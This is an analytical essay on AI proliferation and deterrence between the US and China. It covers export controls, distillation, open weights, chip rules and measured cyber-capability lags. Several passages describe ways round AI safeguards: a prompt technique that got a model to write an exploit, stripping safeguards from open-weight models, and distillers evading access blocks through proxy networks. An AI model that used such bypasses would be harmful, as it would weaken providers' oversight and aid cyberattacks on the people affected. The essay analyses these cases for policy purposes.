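# Proliferation and deterrence among states that each control independent frontier AI models

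## What changes when rival states have separate frontier models

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to new holders. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would not benefit. Both ideas are most familiar from the history of nuclear weapons. They now also apply to artificial intelligence, because firms in the United States and China, which are rivals, build models that can find and exploit flaws in computer systems and may be able to help with biological weapons. Neither government can monitor, limit or switch off the models running in the other country.

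Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability that exists at a given time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that this benchmark moves. A model drops off the frontier when a better one appears, but it keeps its abilities, so a state with last year's model may still have dangerous capabilities.

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, describes them as billions of values that the model learns in training and that effectively constitute it. Training and running a model also require compute: chips, data centres and electricity. A state has independent control of a frontier model when it, or a firm under its jurisdiction, holds the weights and enough compute to run them,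 so that no rival can monitor the model or take it away.

### What a state loses when its rival stops being a customer

Most people use a frontier model by sending requests to the developer's servers, without access to the model's weights. Every exchange therefore passes through a company under a particular government's jurisdiction. On 9 June 2026, for example, the American firm Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a small number of partners doing defensive security work.

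Anthropic can see what customers do with Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions a rule that the firm keeps customer data for 30 days so that its staff can study attempts at misuse. Anthropic also uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange, to block requests that look like work on a cyber attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a blocked request goes to a weaker model instead. A provider can also suspend the account of a customer whose pattern of use looks hostile, or withdraw the model from everyone at once, as Anthropic did three days after the launch.

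These controls are imperfect. Users find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent them all. The firm also had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality in real time, so a foreign intelligence officer with a plausible account could presumably have gained access. But the officer would have been using a model on an American firm's servers, leaving a record there, and the firm could have changed the model overnight.

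All of this disappears when the rival runs its own model. Moonshot AI, a firm in Beijing, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro an open-weight model by publishing its weights, so anyone can download it, run it, and strip out any built-in safety features. Martin reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave the model hacking tasks, it refused none of them, even without a jailbreak. No provider handles the exchanges when users run an open-weight model on their own machines. A closed Chinese model on Chinese servers would still have a provider handling each exchange, but that provider would answer to Beijing.

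Whoever runs a model controls its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying weights, and Anthropic decides who gets which version. A rival state with its own weights makes that decision for itself. A state facing such a rival can't check the server logs or shut off the model, so it has to rely on slower and less precise methods, such as looking for traces of attacks in its own networks, gathering intelligence about the rival's data centres, and limiting chip sales.

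### Who holds frontier models, and who controls the holders

Few firms have frontier models. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. It lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as also building frontier models in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. It names no firm from a third country. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, also includes Alibaba and Baidu among the Chinese developers that publish weights. The Chinese firms are some months behind.

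Frontier developers are companies rather than ministries, so a state's control over a frontier model depends on its control over the company. In the United States, the first hard test of that control came in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order that invited developers to cooperate voluntarily with the government and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that went much further.

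According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. Anthropic called this a minor bypass. It later tested other models on the same material and reports that all of them could write the same exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order could not restrict. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness"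 in handling the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The legal basis was uncertain, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. Letters of this type are fairly routine for chip exports to China, where they require a licence to deal with a particular buyer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Yet Mayer Brown notes that the department had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on a server is not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress.

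The two sides ended the dispute through negotiation rather than a court ruling. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the model became unavailable. Customers regained access the next day. In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary coding. It also promised government evaluators early access to its strongest future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research.

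On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of the open release it had planned. By mid-July officials were dictating which organisations could use new frontier models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, says the arrangement amounts to licensing. The framework behind it was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. That month a senior Pentagon official also threatened uncooperative firms with export controls, in an interview reported in The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

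Beijing has tightened control over its AI talent and technology by other means. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes technology that is already public and access through websites and apps. The American letter, by contrast, covered remote access.

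Both governments have ways to hold a model back, and the US government did so in one evening, but neither can recall weights that a firm has already published. These episodes provide much less evidence about whether either government can steer what its firms build next.

### Deterrence, stability and arms control

During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of deterrence, which Lonergan (2025) summarises in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. In this account, a state combines threats with assurances to stop an adversary from doing something it has not yet done. The state has to communicate the threat clearly and aim it at something the adversary values. The adversary has to believe both the threat and the assurance that it will escape punishment if it holds back, since otherwise restraint gains it nothing. Lonergan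 adds that, with AI, governments will need the cooperation of private developers to carry out such a strategy, and the developers may have different goals.

Deterrence by punishment means threatening an attacker with harm that outweighs its gain from attacking. From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, so neither could expect to win a war by starting one. Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. NATO kept armies in West Germany partly so that a Soviet invasion would stall. A state has to know who attacked it before it can punish them, but a good defence works even against an unidentified attacker.

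Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Missiles with several warheads each weakened it in the Cold War, because one missile fired early could destroy several of the enemy's still in their silos. Beliefs matter here as much as hardware. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of expert papers, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will not give a state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the task is too complex to rehearse and the defender has decoys and other countermeasures. Karl Mueller's reply, in effect, is that a leader who merely fears such a strike may still attack to prevent it. (One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would make the threat of sabotage against a rival's AI projects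 a deliberate policy.)

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. During the Cold War, a missile defense system could look to the other side like preparation for a first strike, because the state that had it would have less to fear from retaliation.

Through arms control, states try to escape such traps by agreeing to limit the development, testing, deployment or use of particular weapons, on the premise that enemies can still share an interest in avoiding war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors used neutron measurements to tell banned Soviet SS-20s from permitted SS-25s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired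 in February 2026.

### How a model differs from a warhead

A state can duplicate a frontier model by copying a file, whereas each additional warhead requires more nuclear material and manufacturing. Almost all the cost of a frontier model is in training it the first time, so a state that obtains stolen or published weights avoids that cost. Compute is still a limit, since a state with few chips can store a thousand copies but run only some of them.

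Nuclear weapons also occupy a narrow niche that governments created and own. Lonergan, borrowing a comparison from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, likens AI more to electricity because it has uses throughout society and private firms lead its development. By its own account, Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people when the order, prompted by one reported jailbreak, led it to withdraw the model from all of them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so an inspector checking the military ones would also have to look into the other state's commercial secrets.

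A model's power is hard to measure. Engineers can test a missile's range and rely on the result, but what a model can do depends on how skilfully someone prompts it and what tools it has, and the next version may arrive before negotiators have agreed on a definition. In the June dispute, Anthropic had full access to its own model and American officials had helped to test its safeguards before the launch, yet the two still took more than two weeks to settle what a single bypass meant. A rival government would have to judge without that access. Even published tests leave room for argument. The networks that Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into had no human defenders, and the British institute cautioned that the results might not apply to a well-defended network.

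Finally, a model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful for both attack and defence, because a flaw must be found before it can be exploited or repaired. In June, the American government kept Mythos 5 from foreigners because it considered the model dangerous, then returned it first to the organisations that protect American infrastructure. A state that denies itself such a model gives up a means of repair as well as a weapon. A state that sees its rival acquire one faces the security dilemma, because it cannot tell from the model alone whether the rival plans to attack or defend. It has even less evidence to judge by than a satellite photograph of a missile silo would provide.

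## How capabilities spread from one state to another

A state that is behind in AI can catch up by doing its own research, learning from published papers and the people who write them, training its models on a rival's outputs, downloading or stealing model weights, or buying or renting more chips. Because these channels provide different things, from finished models (weights) to the means of building or running them (chips), governments that want to slow the spread have ended up with a patchwork of controls.

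### Research, papers and people

A follower state's own research is the hardest channel to block, because the follower already knows that the capability is possible. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls steeply once someone has reached it. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The follower still needs engineers, data and compute, of which compute is the easiest for a rival to withhold.

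Once a method is published, anyone can read it for free, but they need skilled engineers to make it work. Export law mostly does not restrict this kind of spread. China's draft controls exempt technology that is already in academic papers, and American law has a similar exemption.

Staff carry the practical knowledge that papers leave out, which is why Beijing now requires leading AI staff to get approval before they travel. It has also acted against a company that moved abroad. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, describes the case of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with software tools) drew wide attention in spring 2025. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the firm for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks.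 In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and in August Manus declared itself independent again. Such an order can reverse a change of ownership, but it cannot take back any technical knowledge the two staffs had already shared.

### Distillation

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and a developer trains a weaker "student" on the results. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 bilingual training examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from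 the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate the agents.

Distillation transfers selected skills rather than the whole model. The student model must already be reasonably capable, and its developer needs compute for the extra training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to firms short of compute because they can keep the answer to an expensive query and train on it more than once.

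In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. In their joint cybersecurity advisory, the agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

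American developers restrict access from China, so according to the agencies the firms went through cloud providers, resellers that hide the user's identity, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The firms also tested the answers in case the provider had started to degrade their quality.

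Distillation can be quick. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only in June. If they are right, a Chinese company had trained a model on Fable 5's outputs within about three months of its release.

The skills the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot include agentic work, mathematics and software engineering, but not hacking itself. Moonshot would presumably have had trouble collecting answers about hacking because of Fable 5's safeguards. But finding flaws in code draws on many of the same skills as writing it, so a student model could probably get better at hacking without any examples of hacking in its training data.

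Some details in the advisory look unreliable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out, so the dates as printed can't be right. DeepSeek did update V3 later, which might explain the confusion.

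The agencies recommend that American firms try to block distillation by watching for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance, and by sharing information with cloud providers and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If the provider guesses wrong, however, an honest customer pays for bad answers.

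### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. Scale and sophistication are good evidence of effort, but they don't show how much distillation improved the models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American data, and the Chinese firms are the ones in a position to do it.

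China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese firms. In October a ministry spokesperson attributed the companies' rapid development to basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

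Chinese officials had been somewhat more flexible in private. Reuters' sources say that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

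An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three have reasons to favor their own accounts, but the published evidence doesn't show that distillation is the main reason. Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of time and money. However, it doesn't supply the base model they train, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

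In November two committees of the US House of Representatives sided with the agencies. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. The report is a partisan-led political document. Both chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are Republicans, and they use it to argue for a national effort to build American open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, including the September advisory, so the report shouldn't count as separate confirmation of that advisory. The committees have more to add on open-weight models, because they questioned American companies directly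 about them.

### Open weights

An open-weight release gives every country access to the entire model at once. A state can acquire the model in the time it takes to download a file, and needs only enough compute to run it.

The committees' most striking example is a model from Zhipu, the company behind the Z.AI brand. They report that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. American developers have a commercial interest in alarm about free Chinese competitors, but NIST, the US government's standards institute, also identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. The British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with these findings. According to the committees,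 anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to it.

A developer cannot reverse an open release. Users hold the model file on their own machines and can use, copy and modify it, or pass it on under another name, without the developer's involvement. Taking down the original page only affects people who have not yet downloaded the model.

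The developer may not even know who the users are. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the committees it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The delivery company DoorDash said it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had contracted with or paid a Chinese developer, so a regulator searching sales records for users would have missed both. In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Such an order can change what law-abiding organisations use, but it does not affect copies held by a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group.

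### Theft of weights and methods

A state that stole weights could obtain closed models that are more advanced than those it can download. File size is not much of an obstacle. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the individual values that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive and takes under four hours to send over a gigabit connection. A developer can make theft harder by giving few people access to the weights, encrypting them in storage and capping how much data can leave the machines that run them. These measures protect less well against insiders who need access to do their jobs.

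Stolen algorithms and designs are less useful at first than stolen model weights, because the thief still has to train a model, but they can also help with later models. AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) describes one such case. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China. He had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told people it could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing.

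In October, more than two years after the charges, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme that had funded it, and on three companies linked to that programme. China's commerce ministry objected to these sanctions too. Such penalties may discourage future theft, but they come long after the information has been taken.

In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export-control category for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and formally removed the weights category in November 2026. The letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June was issued under other legal powers. In any case, a licensing rule governs companies that transfer weights openly and doesn't stop spies from stealing them.

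### Chips, bought or rented

The other channels depend on chips. Chips carry no capability of their own, but a firm needs them to train on distilled data and to run downloaded or stolen weights. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the policy several times. Chinese buyers have still used both legal and illegal means to get these chips, according to an April investigation announced in the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026).

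Renting chips is an easy way around a ban on selling them. For example, a Chinese firm can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without any hardware entering China. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), released a rule on 15 November to close this route, and the rule took effect four days later.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes an American rule on remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same requirement applies to anyone who already has the chips and later turns them over to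 such customers. Because the rule restricts the chips rather than the remote session, it avoids the old question of whether remote use counts as an export.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Toner mentions clusters of hundreds of thousands of leading chips for training frontier models, so a Chinese customer that stays under the limit has far too few chips to train one. But 760 H100s could run perhaps twenty copies of a model with two trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter. The rule therefore mainly restricts training and large-scale use, and still allows modest use of a finished model.

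The rule counts linked data centres as one so that a customer can't stay under the limit by splitting its rentals among them. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sent there will be diverted to China. Qualifying American companies are exempt from these requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's effect depends heavily on what exporters know, or can plausibly deny knowing, about their customers' customers.

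The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI firms. AsiaOne reports that they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. The controls also push Chinese firms towards distillation, which gets more out of each chip.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government functions.

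The draft also covers cyber weapons. According to Rong, it would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology for finding vulnerabilities. Roughly, the ban applies to tools for attack and the restriction to tools that also serve defence.

For large models in general, the restrictions would apply if a model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are all large enough to qualify. But technology that is already public is exempt, so by 荣's reading the controls would have no practical effect on the published versions of Kimi and Qwen, while ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, gets no exemption. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has fewer than two trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It is also exempt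 because DeepSeek has published its weights.

The exemption reflects the futility of restricting a file that anyone can download. But the commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need permission before publishing a new model above the thresholds. In July, Chinese authorities had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. If the final rules require permission, Beijing could stop future models from spreading as open weights whenever it chose.

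The draft does not restrict remote access, so foreigners could still use a restricted Chinese model on its developer's servers. Companies have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October, pending the final rules.

### The argument over nonproliferation

These controls are all meant to slow the spread of capabilities, which Toner thinks is the wrong main strategy, at least against misuse by terrorists and criminals. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

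Her argument depends on what a policy is meant to restrict. If the aim is to limit who can build the most capable model of the day, there are only a few huge clusters to watch. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become more invasive and less effective.

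The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It argues that nonproliferation was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) says that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

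Toner instead proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Governments would use this time to help infrastructure operators rework their security, to apply the best models to defensive software, and to plan for recovery from attacks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise favours hardening systems, and warns that too much emphasis on nonproliferation could weaken American security.

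Defenders of nonproliferation reply that a single attack could be catastrophic and that nobody is ready for one. Toner accepts both points. She also finds that many advocates, when pressed, want less than a permanent ban, such as a delay of a year or two before open releases and better protection against Chinese theft. She has few objections to that, since delay lengthens the buffer. A reader commenting on *How powerful AIs get cheap* offers a more ambitious defence, hoping that the United States and China will agree, out of self-interest, to keep dangerous systems to themselves. That would require China to stop publishing the weights of its strongest models, and it would do nothing about the threat the two states pose to each other.

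The case for chip controls is stronger against rival states than against terrorists, because a state needs huge computing clusters to stay at the frontier, and limits on chips can affect those. Toner considers chip controls realistic for that purpose. Her case for adaptation has another weakness, which is that defenders may not have enough time. If the House committees are right about Zhipu's model, the buffer for an important hacking capability was about five months. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months just to replace one Chinese model in one of its systems. Power companies and hospitals are unlikely to rebuild their defences faster than that, so they need any extra months the controls can provide.

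| Control | What it can delay | What it cannot prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking accounts and altering answers | Large-scale copying of a new model's skills | Training on answers that a rival has already collected |
| Securing weights and designs | Theft of closed models | A rival's independent development of an equal model |
| Limits on chip sales and rentals | Training of the largest models, and use on a large scale | Use of chips that a rival already has or makes itself |
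| Limits on travel and company sales | The loss of key staff and firms | Use of what those people have already published or taught |
| Licences for open-weight releases | Public access to the next model | Use of any model that is already public |

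## How far behind the follower is

The five-month buffer for Zhipu's model comes from comparing a single open-weight model with a single closed one. Government testers and independent researchers have measured the gap more systematically, mostly by comparing open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed American ones.

### How testers turn a score into months

A capability lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. To measure it, testers give the follower's model a test, find the earliest leading model that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases. For example, if Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, does about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, the lag is four months.

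Much of the evidence on hacking comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses built in. Testers give the model a foothold and let it try to reach a goal on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the best-known of these ranges, "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network and stealing passwords to copying out data, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that averages 16 steps has therefore done a good deal less than half the work.

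ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests the narrower skill of writing exploits, code that turns a flaw in a program into something an attacker can use. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets with each. Crashing the program is an early milestone, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target.

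The size of the gap depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, against GPT-5 on two sets of hacking problems. Kimi scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5 on one set, but the scores were 50.5 and 65.6 on the other. Luck also affects the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its true ability, and that testers usually run more closed models than open ones. Closed models therefore get more chances at an early lucky score, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

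Developers also update models without renaming them, which makes it harder to date when the leader reached a given capability. A month after the launch of Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The launch version had completed it in 3.

A larger difficulty is that a lag can be measured only after the follower has reached the leader's earlier level. DeepSeek's R1, for example, crossed one threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. But a defender wants to know how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

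### The measurements of 2026

AISI published its first estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. On the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, so AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

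The range result comes from fewer tests, and AISI treats it as the weaker evidence. It also varied between Chinese developers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier for hacking. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found that its cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6.

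Later that month AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3, and it looked much further behind. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives its ExploitBench score as 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on the 41 flaws, while the American models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, CAISI (2026) reports, K3 reached step 17 on average and the Americans step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they were comparing abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get. (Because the same safeguards limit what distillation can pick up, they may also explain part of K3's weakness.)

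Comparing K3's July scores with those of older American models gives a lag in months, which the gap of 44 percentage points does not. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, so K3's 17 puts it about five months behind. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that no model had completed the range before Mythos Preview did in April. K3 completed it about three months later in one of ten attempts, though Mythos Preview had done so more often. K3 scored so far below the leaders largely because they had just made an unusually big jump.

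Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from different benchmarks into indexes of general and cyber capability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had the highest cyber score of any open-weight model, a level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised this result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public.

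Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months, so by its figures open models are further behind on hacking than they are overall. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, matching its overall ability to a model from December 2025 and its cyber ability to one from February 2026. The two organisations use different tests, and their disagreement suggests that any of these figures could easily be off by a month or two.

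AISI measured the gap again in December, using three new ranges with stronger security measures. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the Chinese model with one Anthropic released in June. Martin reports that on a small corporate network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy. Each of K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42.

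There were too few attempts to say much more than that the models are "comparable". Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between roughly 7% and 65%, so the results give no reason to think that the Chinese model is better.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the aim was to make the model less able to write working exploits. The model still matched Mythos 5 on the ranges, perhaps because a long attack also takes planning and persistence. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more of the later training that improves such skills. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. It may still trail by more on writing exploits, where K3 was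 weakest.

### A steady lag and a rising level

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
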